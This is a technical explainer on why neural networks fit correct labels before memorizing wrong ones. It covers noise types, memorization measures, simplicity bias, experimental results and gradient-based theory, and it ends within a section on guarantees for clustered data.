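# Why neural networks learn correct labels before memorizing wrong ones, and when this protects them

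## What are label noise, memorization and simplicity bias?

Label noise means wrong labels in a machine-learning system's training data. Neural networks, the layered functions with millions of adjustable numbers behind most current AI, often learn the pattern in the correct labels well before they reproduce the wrong ones. Several training methods rely on this order, which holds only under certain conditions.

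Suppose a training set has 10,000 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and 20% of the cats are labeled "dog", while all the dogs are labeled correctly. The noise rate, the fraction of all training examples with wrong labels, is then 10%, or 1,000 pictures. A network trained on these photographs could learn what separates cats from dogs and classify the mislabeled cats as cats. Its answers would then differ from a tenth of the training labels, but it would do well on new photographs. It could also learn the same distinction plus the 1,000 exceptions, one by one, and reproduce every label. But if the labelers mostly mistook long-haired cats for dogs, the network could learn "long-haired cats are dogs" as a general rule and apply it to cats it has never seen.

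### Kinds of label noise

Researchers describe label noise with a transition table, which has a row for each true class and a column for each label. Each entry gives the probability that an example of the row's class receives the column's label. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, write the entry as T_ij(X) = P(label j | true class i, X), where X is the example. The tables below add foxes as a third class.

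Symmetric noise spreads the errors evenly over the other classes. With noise rate ε and K classes, a label is right with probability 1 − ε and takes each wrong value with probability ε/(K − 1). At a noise rate of 20%:

| True class | Label "cat" | Label "dog" | Label "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| dog | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| fox | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Some papers instead pick a fraction of the examples and give each one a random label from all K classes, including the true one. With ten classes, relabeling 40% of the examples this way produces a noise rate of only 36%.

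In class-dependent noise the chance of each wrong label depends on the true class and on nothing else. The cat-and-dog collection is an example, provided the errors fall at random among the cats:

| True class | Label "cat" | Label "dog" | Label "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| fox | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A version common in experiments is pair-flip noise, in which all mislabeled examples from a class get the label of the same other class. For instance, mislabeled cats are labeled as dogs, dogs as foxes and foxes as cats.

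Instance-dependent noise varies with the example, so a single row per class no longer describes it. Suppose a quarter of the cat photographs are blurred:

| True class and picture | Label "cat" | Label "dog" | Label "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, sharp (three quarters of cats) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| cat, blurred (one quarter of cats) | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0 |

Averaged over all cats, this gives the same 80% and 20% as before. But most of the blurred cats are labeled "dog", so predicting "dog" for a blurred cat matches the training labels more often than predicting "cat".

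Adversarial label noise comes from someone who chooses which examples to mislabel. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) distinguishes it from ordinary noise by the attacker's intent to do the most damage. The attacker changes only the labels, not the pictures. The attacker can choose which labels to change at random or pick a subset for greater effect (*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, 2025).

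| True class and picture | Label "cat" | Label "dog" | Label "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, on the attacker's list (a fifth of cats) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| cat, not on the list | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average is again 80% and 20%. How much harm the labels do depends on how the attacker made the list, and the noise rate doesn't show that.

Human labeling errors are instance-dependent. Wei and colleagues paid crowd workers to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny images in ten classes, with three workers per image. Labels from a single worker were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote of the three cut this to 9%. Workers confused trucks with automobiles far more often than most other pairs. The researchers then grouped the images of each class into five clusters of similar images and compared the error rates across clusters with those of artificial class-dependent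 noise. A statistical test firmly rejected the hypothesis that the human errors depended on class alone. Researchers use symmetric and pair-flip noise mainly because they are convenient for experiments.

### How common wrong labels are

The most thorough recent count of label errors is for RVL-CDIP, a set of 400,000 scanned documents in sixteen categories that researchers use to test document classifiers. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, put the error rate at about 10.5%, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters, after seven student volunteers checked every label by hand over about two years. Only 3.8% of the documents belong in a different category, while 5.2% fit none of the sixteen and 1.5% fit more than one. The error rate depends on category definitions that the auditors wrote themselves, because the original release had none.

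Error rates in other datasets are quite different. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect in the validation set of ImageNet, a well-known image collection, but made no claim about the training set. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3% across ten test sets. In object detection, where annotators draw boxes around objects and name them, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) found wrong class names on only 0.1% to 2.6% of objects in four datasets. Missing boxes were a much larger problem. An error rate of around 10% is realistic for some classification data, but no single figure applies to all of it.

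### How a classifier learns

A classifier takes an input, here the pixels of a photograph, and returns a probability for each class. These probabilities depend on the classifier's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training starts from random parameters and changes them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the labels. The usual loss for one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label in the data. It is 0.01 when that probability is 99% and 4.6 when it is 1%. The total loss adds up these values in the same way for all examples, whether their labels are right or wrong.

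Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form, does this on a small random batch of examples at a time. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and training usually takes many. Training accuracy is the share of training examples for which the network's top answer matches the label, and test accuracy is the same share on examples not used in training. When some labels are wrong, the useful measure is clean test accuracy, measured against correct labels.

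In the photo collection, a network that cannot tell the mislabeled cats from the others minimizes its loss by giving every cat picture an 80% probability of "cat" and a 20% probability of "dog". Its top answer is still always "cat". Its average loss on the cat pictures is 0.50, and training can reduce this further only if the network finds something that distinguishes the mislabeled pictures.

Most modern networks have the capacity for this because they are overparameterized, meaning they have more parameters than training examples. For *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits. Its first layer alone has over three million parameters, while the standard training set has 60,000 images.

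### Memorization

To memorize a label, in the sense used here, is to fit a training label that cannot be predicted from what other examples share. Usage varies, and Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in deep learning*, complain that many authors use the word for any kind of learning or fitting. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, give the idea an exact form. For a training procedure A, a training set S and its i-th example, with input x_i and label y_i:

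mem(A, S, i) = P[a network trained on S predicts y_i for x_i] − P[a network trained on S without example i predicts y_i for x_i]

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the starting parameters. Suppose a cat image is mislabeled "dog", and the network predicts "dog" for it in every training run that includes the image and in 3% of the runs that leave it out. Its score is 1 − 0.03 = 0.97. For an ordinary, correctly labeled cat image, the network nearly always predicts "cat" in both cases, so the score is close to zero.

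A network can memorize because no two photographs are alike in every pixel. If it has enough parameters, training can tie a label to the accidental details of one picture while leaving its answers for nearly all the others unchanged. Gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find such a network, but in practice it does. Arpit and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which networks fitted pure noise without needing much longer training. According to Feldman and Zhang, standard training typically reaches 95–100% training accuracy, usually fitting the mislabeled examples too, even when test accuracy is much lower. Fitting every training label, including the wrong ones, is called interpolation.

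Networks also memorize some correct labels. Feldman and Zhang estimated memorization scores by training 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of ImageNet. About 32% of the examples scored 0.3 or more, and the high-scoring examples they looked at were a mixture of mislabeled pictures and unusual pictures with correct labels.

Experiments with label noise mostly use a measure that takes less computation, the memorized fraction, which is the share of mislabeled training examples for which the network predicts the wrong label it was given. The two measures can disagree. If all the long-haired cats are labeled "dog", a network will predict "dog" even for a long-haired cat outside its training set. The memorized fraction is then high, but Feldman and Zhang's score for each picture is near zero, because the network has learned a false rule from the other long-haired cats.

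### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of gradient-based training to find simple functions before complex ones. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) summarizes theories in which networks start with simple functions and add complexity only as far as the data require, which would keep them from overfitting. Some authors instead use the term to mean that training tends to end on a simple function out of the many that fit the data.

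All of this depends on what "simple" means, and researchers have made it precise in several ways.

- Low frequency. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, break a function into waves, as one breaks a sound into tones. Simple functions consist of slow waves. They vary over the whole input space "without local fluctuations".
- Few decision boundaries near the data. A decision boundary is a place where the network's answer changes from one class to another. Arpit and colleagues call an example critical if changing each pixel by at most a small amount r can alter the predicted class. The fraction of critical examples, the critical sample ratio, is their measure of complexity.
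- Closeness to a linear function. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, ask how much of a network's success a linear classifier (one that only takes a weighted sum of the inputs) can account for. With F the network's prediction, L the linear classifier's and Y the label, they compute I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L). The first term is the information that F carries about Y, and the second is what F still adds for someone who already knows L. Even when the linear classifier accounts for nearly everything, the network's own decision boundary can be very complicated.

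Memorizing a single exception makes the learned function more complex by each of these measures. The network has to give one picture a different answer from its near neighbors, which requires high-frequency components, puts a decision boundary close to the data and makes the function less linear.

Measures of simplicity still differ, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* that a broadly applicable one "remains elusive". They propose following a network's output along straight lines between pairs of data points, fitting a polynomial to it, and averaging the degrees of the polynomial's terms, weighted by the size of their coefficients. A low average means the network behaves almost linearly.

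### Simplicity as protection

This report examines the claim that training finds the true rule first if that rule is simpler than the errors. During this phase, called early learning, the network predicts the true class even for many of the mislabeled examples, so simplicity bias protects it from wrong labels. Arpit and colleagues reported such an order in 2017, and later work has given mathematical reasons for it. Overparameterized networks go on to fit the wrong labels as well, so the protection lasts only as long as something prevents this.

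*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) measures a solution by its description length, which is the number of bits needed to write down the model plus the number needed to write down the labels for someone who has the model. For the 5,000 cats, a model that gives every cat an 80% probability of "cat" leaves about 3,600 bits of labels to write down. A model that has memorized the exceptions leaves none, but it has to specify which 1,000 of the 5,000 pictures they are, and that also takes about 3,600 bits. Memorizing random errors therefore saves nothing. If the mislabeled cats are exactly the long-haired ones, a short extra rule saves nearly all of the 3,600 bits, so the shortest description of the data includes the mistake. For this reason, Marty and colleagues call simplicity bias a double-edged sword. Real networks are not ideal compressors,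 since they do eventually memorize random errors, but counting bits this way reveals two conditions that the claim assumes.

Parts of the true rule may not be simple. A correctly labeled hairless cat, if it is the only one in the dataset, is as much an exception to what the network has learned so far as a mislabeled cat is. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that many datasets have a long tail of such rare cases, and that a learner may have to memorize them to predict well. Whatever holds back the learning of wrong labels can then also hold back the learning of these correct ones.

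The other condition is that the errors are not simple. Rahaman and colleagues added waves of different frequencies to the training targets of a digit-recognition task. Low-frequency waves lowered the network's best performance during training because the network fitted them early, along with the true signal, while high-frequency waves hardly affected it. Errors in real datasets can have this kind of regularity. Larson and Leach moved 3,878 documents out of the "letter" category, and 84% of them were memos. They found that a model trained on such labels learns the mistaken convention and is confident in it, so software that finds label errors by checking where a model disagrees with its labels could not replace the two years of checking by hand.

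## Do networks fit correct labels before wrong ones?

Networks fit correct labels before wrong ones when the errors are random, and researchers have observed this in several kinds of network and on several image datasets. But the early experiments compared networks trained on real labels with networks trained on random ones, which only shows that real labels are quicker to learn. To see whether a single network learns correct labels first, researchers had to mix correct and wrong labels in one training set and track the mislabeled examples epoch by epoch.

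### Fitting purely random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained standard image classifiers on them. Nothing in the images could predict these labels, yet a small version of the Inception image-recognition network, with 1.6 million parameters, reached 100% training accuracy. It scored 9.8% on test images, about the same as guessing among ten classes. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images and scored 86% on the test images. The team used the same training settings for both, and the random labels took only a small constant factor longer to fit. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95% of the random labels.

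The team also proved that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can produce any chosen outputs for n different inputs of d numbers each. The network first computes the same weighted sum of each input, which places all the inputs along a line. Then n hidden units switch on one after another along the line, with one input between each switching point and the next. Each unit affects only the inputs beyond its switching point, so the units' weights can be chosen in order, each making the next output correct without changing the earlier ones. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 numbers each, this comes to about 103,000 weights, roughly 6% of the number in the small Inception network.

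Zhang and colleagues mainly challenged theorists' explanations of why networks do well on new data. Many of these explanations relied on limits to what a model can fit. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well a class of models can match random plus-or-minus labels. When the models can match them perfectly, it is close to 1 and guarantees nothing about new examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that networks may still generalize, but that their architecture is usually not enough to explain why they do. For label noise, the result means that limited capacity will not stop a typical modern network from fitting wrong labels. Anything that delays this has to come from the training process or the data.

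Zhang and colleagues also relabeled only part of CIFAR-10 at random. (About a tenth of the relabeled images kept their true class by chance.) Whatever share of the images was relabeled, the networks fitted the whole training set, though more slowly as the share grew. The final test error rose steadily toward 90%, the error rate of random guessing. So one network can learn the general pattern and also memorize many exceptions. But these test errors were measured at the end of training, so we can't tell from them which labels the network fitted first.

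In *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, Gu and Tresp (2019) trained an eleven-layer network on CIFAR-10. With true labels, training accuracy rose immediately. With random labels, the network went through a slow "hunting stage" before fitting the data quickly. They also generated images that strongly activated one class in one network and fed them to another. Networks trained on true labels responded almost identically, even when their starting parameters, sizes and designs differed. Networks trained on random labels responded differently even when they shared a design, and when only some labels were random, the differences grew with the share of random labels.

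A network trained on random labels evidently still learns some properties of the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) first trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then continued on fresh images. The first stage sometimes helped the later training and sometimes hurt it.

### Real data against noise

If a network can memorize anything, it might be memorizing ordinary data as well. Arpit and colleagues looked for differences between the two cases.

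The researchers trained a network for one epoch 100 times, each time with new starting parameters and a new data order, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. If all examples were equally hard, the counts would vary only by chance, like the number of heads in 100 tosses of the same biased coin. With an average error rate of 30%, for instance, nearly every count would lie between 20 and 40. When the researchers replaced the images with random pixels, the counts followed this pattern closely. On real data they spread much more widely, because the network got many examples right in nearly every run and others wrong in nearly every run. Some real examples are therefore reliably easy and others reliably hard. For real images with random labels, the counts also varied by more than chance, though much less than on real data, which suggests that the network found some shared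 patterns even there.

Another test measured how long networks took to reach 100% training accuracy. If the labels follow a rule, additional examples mostly repeat what the network has already learned, but if the network has to memorize, it must learn each additional example separately. Arpit and colleagues found that enlarging the training set lengthened training on both real and noisy data, but far more on noisy data. They made the noisy data by replacing some images with random pixels, so the result concerns memorization in general and gives little direct evidence about wrong labels on real photographs.

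The evidence closest to label noise comes from the critical sample ratio, the share of images for which a tiny change to the pixels can change the predicted class. To estimate it, the researchers took images that the network had not trained on and searched near each one for a version that the network classified differently. No pixel could change by more than 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, which a person would not notice. The search repeatedly moved the pixels in a direction that changed the network's output, with some random jitter so that it wouldn't get stuck where the output's slope was zero.

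The ratio rises with memorization because each memorized exception adds a decision boundary near the data. After thousands of exceptions, many unseen images lie close to a boundary. Arpit and colleagues measured the ratio on unseen images because training keeps pushing the boundaries away from the training images, even after the network fits their labels. On training images, the ratio therefore rises and then falls.

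They then gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training examples, in both the handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on held-out images peaked while training accuracy was still low, then fell as training accuracy kept rising and the critical sample ratio increased greatly. Each network trained on both correct and wrong labels, so this is evidence that a single network fits the correct ones first. A network with high held-out accuracy and low training accuracy must be disagreeing mostly with the wrong labels. The evidence is still indirect, because the researchers did not track the mislabeled examples separately.

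### Simple functions first

Nakkiran and colleagues linked the order of learning to the simplicity of the functions learned, mostly using correctly labeled data. When their network first did as well as a linear classifier at telling the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, that classifier accounted, by their measure, for 79% of the information the network's predictions carried about the label.

Any two classifiers that are usually right will often agree, so the researchers compared that number with a control, an invented classifier that was equally informative about the label but made its errors at random. The control accounted for 52%. The gap was wider, 74% against 27%, on an artificial task where the label depended on the sign of one weighted sum of the inputs plus the sine of another, which gives a roughly straight boundary with a ripple in it.

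Slightly more complex models explained the network's performance later in training, as the linear model had earlier. Nakkiran and colleagues trained an 18-layer network to separate five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five and compared it with smaller networks of two, four and six layers. Each small network explained nearly all of the large one's performance up to some point in training, and the deeper ones did so for longer. The phases were less distinct than with linear models. For the six-layer network, the figures were 72% against 40% for the control. The large network also kept what it had learned early, even after it had fitted every training label.

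Label noise appears only in their illustrations. In one, the data are points in a disc, a wavy curve separates the two classes, and 10% of the labels are wrong. The network's boundary is almost straight at first, then follows the wave, and finally bends around individual mislabeled points. In another, the researchers first made a network fit randomly labeled points together with the training data. When they continued training on the training data alone, the network fitted all of it but did not improve on new points. The usual order therefore depends on starting from ordinary random parameters, or at least ones that don't already contain a lot of memorized noise.

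### Following the mislabeled examples

Researchers can measure memorization directly by sorting the network's predictions on mislabeled training examples into three groups: the true class, the wrong label the network was trained on, and any other class. The share that match the wrong label is the memorized fraction. This requires knowing the true labels, so researchers usually start with a clean dataset and add the errors themselves.

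Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, trained ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 after randomly replacing 40% of the labels. (If they drew the new labels from all ten classes, as their formula suggests, about 36% of the labels were wrong.) With the usual loss, the network at first predicted the true class for many of the mislabeled images, despite being trained on the wrong labels. As training continued, it predicted the true class for fewer of them and memorized the wrong labels.

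The most detailed measurements come from Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. They trained a plain network with two hidden layers of 512 units and about 670,000 parameters on MNIST, the standard set of 60,000 handwritten training digits. Training lasted 200 epochs and used Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each parameter. The noise was symmetric, and the new label for each selected image was always a wrong one. They repeated the training ten times at each noise rate, with new starting parameters and new label errors each time. The table gives the averages.

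| Noise rate | Mislabeled images assigned their true class at epoch 5 | Epoch of best clean test accuracy | Epoch when memorized fraction reaches 10% | Epoch when it reaches 50% | Best clean test accuracy | Clean test accuracy at epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 5.6 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 4.9 | 12.0 | 20.1 | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 4.1 | 11.8 | 20.9 | 94.8% | 43.0% |
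| 80% | 82.8% | 3.1 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 86.3% | 20.0% |

At epoch 5 the network had memorized at most 3% of the wrong labels at each of these noise rates. It classified the mislabeled images almost as accurately as images it had never seen, so the individual wrong labels had hardly any effect yet. Even at a noise rate of 80%, it assigned more than four fifths of the mislabeled digits to their true class. By epoch 200 it had memorized 96% to 98% of the wrong labels, and its accuracy on new digits had dropped to little more than the share of correct labels in the training set.

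The memorized fraction reached 10% several epochs after test accuracy peaked. Part of the gap comes from the 10% threshold, which is a convention. Predictions that match neither the true class nor the given label may also contribute. With 80% label noise, these predictions grew to 36% of the mislabeled images around epoch 16, then fell to 3% by the end. A network can stop predicting the true class well before it reproduces the wrong label, so the memorized fraction alone understates the early damage.

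It can also overstate memorization, because some predictions match a wrong label by accident. Baygorrea and Gomes corrected for this with a chance level. Take the 7s that carry the label "8". Their chance level is the share of all training 7s, including the correctly labeled ones, that the network calls 8. Averaging this over all the mislabeled images gives M_chance, and the corrected fraction is

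κ = (M − M_chance) / (1 − M_chance)

where M is the memorized fraction. For symmetric noise up to 80% the correction is small. With pair-flip noise at a rate of 40%, where every mislabeled 7 has the label "8", the memorized fraction was already 21% after one epoch, but the chance level was 19%. The network was calling some 7s "8" whether or not their own labels were wrong. The uncorrected fraction reached 10% at epoch 1.8 on average and the corrected one at epoch 6.9.

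The pattern under symmetric noise held when Baygorrea and Gomes changed the training method or replaced the digits with small pictures of clothing. In every case, the network's final test accuracy, averaged over the four noise rates, was 36 to 40 percentage points below its best. With ordinary SGD, the noisy runs went on to fit at least 99.9% of the training labels, typically between epochs 113 and 122, whereas runs with only correct labels reached that level around epoch 18. The exact epochs shouldn't carry over to other settings, because the experiments used one network design, small images and artificial noise. But Liu and colleagues saw the same order of learning in a much deeper network trained on color photographs.

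### "Clean before wrong" and "easy before hard"

Papers on label noise often treat two claims as one. The first is that a network fits correctly labeled examples before mislabeled ones. The second is that it fits easy examples, which follow widely shared patterns, before hard ones, which don't. When errors are random, a mislabeled example is almost always hard, because nothing in the other examples supports its label. The second claim then already implies that the network will fit most correct labels before the wrong ones, so experiments with random errors cannot show that correctness itself has any effect. It is hard to see how it could, since the loss treats correct and wrong labels the same way.

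Correct labels that are hard to learn are one way to distinguish the claims. In the artificial task with the rippled boundary, every label is correct, but a linear rule gets only about 80% of them right, and the network learned that linear part first. The real examples that Arpit and colleagues' networks reliably got wrong after one epoch also had their original labels. In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) followed two larger image networks for up to 4,000 epochs, on data with and without added label noise. The networks first learned general features. They then memorized mislabeled examples in the data with added noise and fitted unusual examples in the data without it. Sharon and Dar placed the boundary between these phases by hand. Because the evidence about unusual examples comes from separate runs without added noise, the results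 show that networks fit both kinds late, but not which kind a network would fit first if both were in the same training set.

Networks fit some correct labels late even on MNIST, one of the easiest datasets in use. At a noise rate of 20%, Baygorrea and Gomes measured a training accuracy of 79.0% at epoch 5, which leaves 12,600 of the 60,000 labels unfitted. Since the network had memorized at most 3% of the 12,000 wrong labels, between 600 and 960 of the unfitted labels (5% to 8%) must have been correct. The network therefore fitted correct labels before wrong ones on average, but not for several hundred individual images.

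Wrong labels can also contain a pattern. Baygorrea and Gomes trained some networks on digits whose labels were all wrong. A 7 could have any label except "7", and a network can learn that regularity. Final test accuracy was 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from random guessing, because the networks had learned to avoid the true class. When the researchers instead drew every label at random from all ten classes, so that about a tenth were correct by chance, test accuracy was 10.1%, which suggests the networks had learned nothing that generalized.

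"Easy before hard" therefore describes the experiments better than "clean before wrong." Unlike "clean before wrong," it also predicts that the order would weaken or reverse if wrong labels followed a pattern as simple as the true rule, or simpler. The order is in fact weak in some image collections labeled from web pages, and networks fit the wrong labels first on certain arithmetic tasks.

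## Why does gradient descent fit the consistent labels first?

Gradient descent fits consistent labels first because their effects on the network add up, while the effects of random errors largely cancel. Each example pushes the parameters toward predicting its own label, so a change that helps fit many examples happens faster than a change that helps fit only one. Theorists have proved versions of this for linear classifiers, for very wide networks that train as if they had a fixed kernel, and for small networks that learn their own features, all under strong assumptions about the data.

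### The majority of gradients

Suppose the network gives the same probability of "cat" to each of the 5,000 cat photographs, 1,000 of which are labeled "dog". With the usual loss, each example pushes the network's score for "cat" up or down with a strength equal to the gap between its label (1 for "cat", 0 for "dog") and the predicted probability.

| Probability of "cat" | Push from each correct label (up) | All 4,000 together | Push from each wrong label (down) | All 1,000 together |
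|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2,000 | 0.5 | 500 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1,200 | 0.7 | 700 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 800 | 0.8 | 800 |

At the start, every example contributes equally to the gradient, so the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones four to one. As the network gets better at recognizing cats, the gradient from the correct labels shrinks and the gradient from the wrong ones grows. The two cancel when the network gives cat pictures an 80% probability of being cats, which is the best prediction for a network that cannot tell the mislabeled cats from the others. Each mislabeled picture now contributes four times as much as a correctly labeled one, but progress from there is slow because the details that distinguish each mislabeled picture are unique to it.

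Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, calculated how much learning speeds up when examples' gradients agree. Suppose m examples each contribute a gradient of length g. The sum of these gradients has squared length mg² if they are all at right angles, and m²g² if they all point the same way. A small step reduces the loss in proportion to this squared length, so 1,000 aligned gradients reduce it 1,000 times as fast as 1,000 perpendicular ones. Correctly labeled examples are more alike as a group than mislabeled ones, so Chatterjee expected networks to learn them faster. This advantage should shrink as the noise rate rises, because fewer correct labels are left to reinforce one another. In measurements reported in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022), gradients aligned more closely among correctly labeled examples than among mislabeled ones, which supports the basic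 idea.

*Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) argues that this reasoning holds only at the beginning of training, while the network still misclassifies most examples. Once it gets the ordinary examples right, a small set of difficult ones strongly influences the gradient. The table shows the same shift. So agreement among gradients can explain why the network fits the correct labels first, but a full explanation must also cover what happens when the gradients from those labels shrink.

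### Both phases in a linear classifier

Liu and colleagues proved that even a classifier that only computes a weighted sum of its inputs can go through both phases. Their data form two clouds of points in d dimensions, one for each class, with centers at v and −v, where v has length 1. Each coordinate also contains random Gaussian variation with standard deviation σ. Although σ is small, d is so large that the total length of the variation, about σ√d, is far more than the distance of 2 between the centers. Every point therefore has a small part that it shares with its class and a large part that is nearly unique to it.

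To add label noise, they replace each label with a coin toss with probability Δ. Half of the coin tosses give the right label anyway, so the noise rate is about Δ/2. The gradient of the loss for one class is

(1/n) Σ (p_i − y_i) x_i

where n is the number of examples, x_i is the i-th point, p_i is the predicted probability of the class, and y_i is 1 if the point carries that class's label and 0 otherwise. The factor p_i − y_i is the push from the table.

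Their theorem holds for any Δ between 0 and 1, provided that σ is below some limit that depends on Δ and that d/n lies between 1 − Δ/2 and 1. With a probability that approaches 1 as n and d grow, there is then a training step T, at least of order 1/η for step size η, with these properties:

- Before step T, the updates stay well aligned with v, and at step T the classifier assigns more of the mislabeled examples to their true class than it did at the start.
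- Between the start and step T, the factors p_i − y_i shrink for correctly labeled examples and grow for mislabeled ones.
- If training continues forever, the classifier ends up reproducing every label, including the wrong ones.

The detailed version assumes for convenience that Δ is at most 1/2. Under that assumption, the cosine of the angle between the update direction and v is at least 1/6 throughout the early phase, whereas a random direction in so many dimensions would have a cosine near zero. Accuracy on the mislabeled examples, measured against their true classes, rises from at most 50.01% to more than 99.99%.

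At the start of training, the factors p_i − y_i are all about the same size, so the update is roughly an average of the points, each multiplied by the sign of its label. Along v, a correct label contributes +1 and a wrong one −1. If Δ is 0.4, for example, 80% of the labels are correct and 20% are wrong, so the average along v is 0.6. Each point's unique part is much longer, but these parts point in random directions, so their average has a length of only about σ√(d/n), which is less than σ.

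The condition on d/n makes memorization possible. A linear classifier can match any labels on up to d points in general position, so with enough dimensions some direction always separates the exceptions. With 10,000 examples and Δ = 0.4, the theorem requires between 8,000 and 10,000 dimensions. The condition on σ is also strict. The proof guarantees a cosine of only 1/50 between the classifier and v at step T, so the 99.99% figure requires σ to be about 0.005 or less. For σ√d to exceed 2, the data would then need more than 160,000 dimensions. Liu and colleagues saw the same two phases in a much smaller simulation, with 50 points in 100 dimensions, σ = 0.1 and 40% of the labels flipped at random. This simulation lies outside the theorem's range because it has more dimensions than points, which suggests that the phases do not depend on the theorem's exact conditions.

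The theorem shows that early learning followed by memorization does not require depth or learned features. The gradient in a deep network has the same form, with the derivatives of the network's outputs in place of the points x_i, and a wrong label affects it only through p_i − y_i. Liu and colleagues built the ELR method on this observation.

### Fast and slow directions

We can calculate exactly how long the early phase lasts if the kernel is fixed. The kernel value K_ij measures how much a training step that raises the network's output on example i also raises it on example j. It is the inner product of the output's gradients at the two examples. K_ij changes as the network learns, but very little if the network is very wide and starts with large enough weights.

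Let r be the list of errors, label minus output, on all the training examples. With a squared-error loss and very small steps, r changes at the rate −Kr. The matrix K has eigenvectors, patterns of values across the training set that K only multiplies by a number, the eigenvalue λ_i. The part of the error along eigenvector i shrinks as

exp(−λ_i t)

where t is training time. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues depend on the inputs and the network, not on the labels. The labels determine only how much of the error lies along each eigenvector.

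Suppose 1,000 points form two tight clusters of 500, with true labels +1 and −1, and 100 labels in each cluster are flipped, a noise rate of 20%. The vector of all 1,000 labels has squared length 1,000. It agrees with the true labeling on 800 points and disagrees on 200, so its component along the true labeling has squared length (800 − 200)²/1,000 = 360. The remaining 640 comes from the flipped labels. If the flips are random, this 640 is spread over the other 999 directions, at about 0.64 each.

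Now let K_ij be 1 for a point with itself, 0.99 for two points in the same cluster, and 0 for points in different clusters. The true labeling is then an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 + 499 × 0.99, or about 495. The pattern with the same value on all 1,000 points has the same eigenvalue, but none of the label vector lies along it, because each cluster has the same number of flips. The other 998 eigenvalues are 0.01. Starting from an output of zero, the network's outputs in the +1 cluster are:

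| Time t | Output on correctly labeled points | Output on flipped points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 47 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| 500 | 1.00 | −0.99 |

By time 0.01, the network has learned the cluster's average label, which is 0.6. From then until about time 47, its output has the right sign on all 1,000 points, including those with flipped labels, so stopping training anywhere in that period corrects every wrong label. At time 500, the network has memorized the wrong labels.

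The length of this window depends on how similar the points in a cluster are. If K_ij is 0.5 instead of 0.99 within each cluster, the eigenvalues are 250.5 and 0.5, and the network starts to give flipped points their wrong sign at time 0.94, only about 50 times as long as it needs to learn the clusters. If K_ij is zero for every pair of different points, all eigenvalues equal 1, and the network fits each label at the same speed, right or wrong. (For some kernels stopping early does not help even though the eigenvalues differ, which matters for the question of whether memorization always hurts.)

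### A guarantee for clustered data

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) proved a version of this for neural networks in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*. They assume that the inputs have length 1 and lie in K clusters of roughly equal size, each within a radius ε₀ of its center. Each cluster belongs to one class, but a class can contain several clusters. Each class has a numerical label between −1 and 1, and the labels of different classes differ by at least δ. At most a fraction ρ of the labels in each cluster are wrong. The network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation function, and gradient descent trains only that layer's weights, from random initial values, with a squared-error loss.

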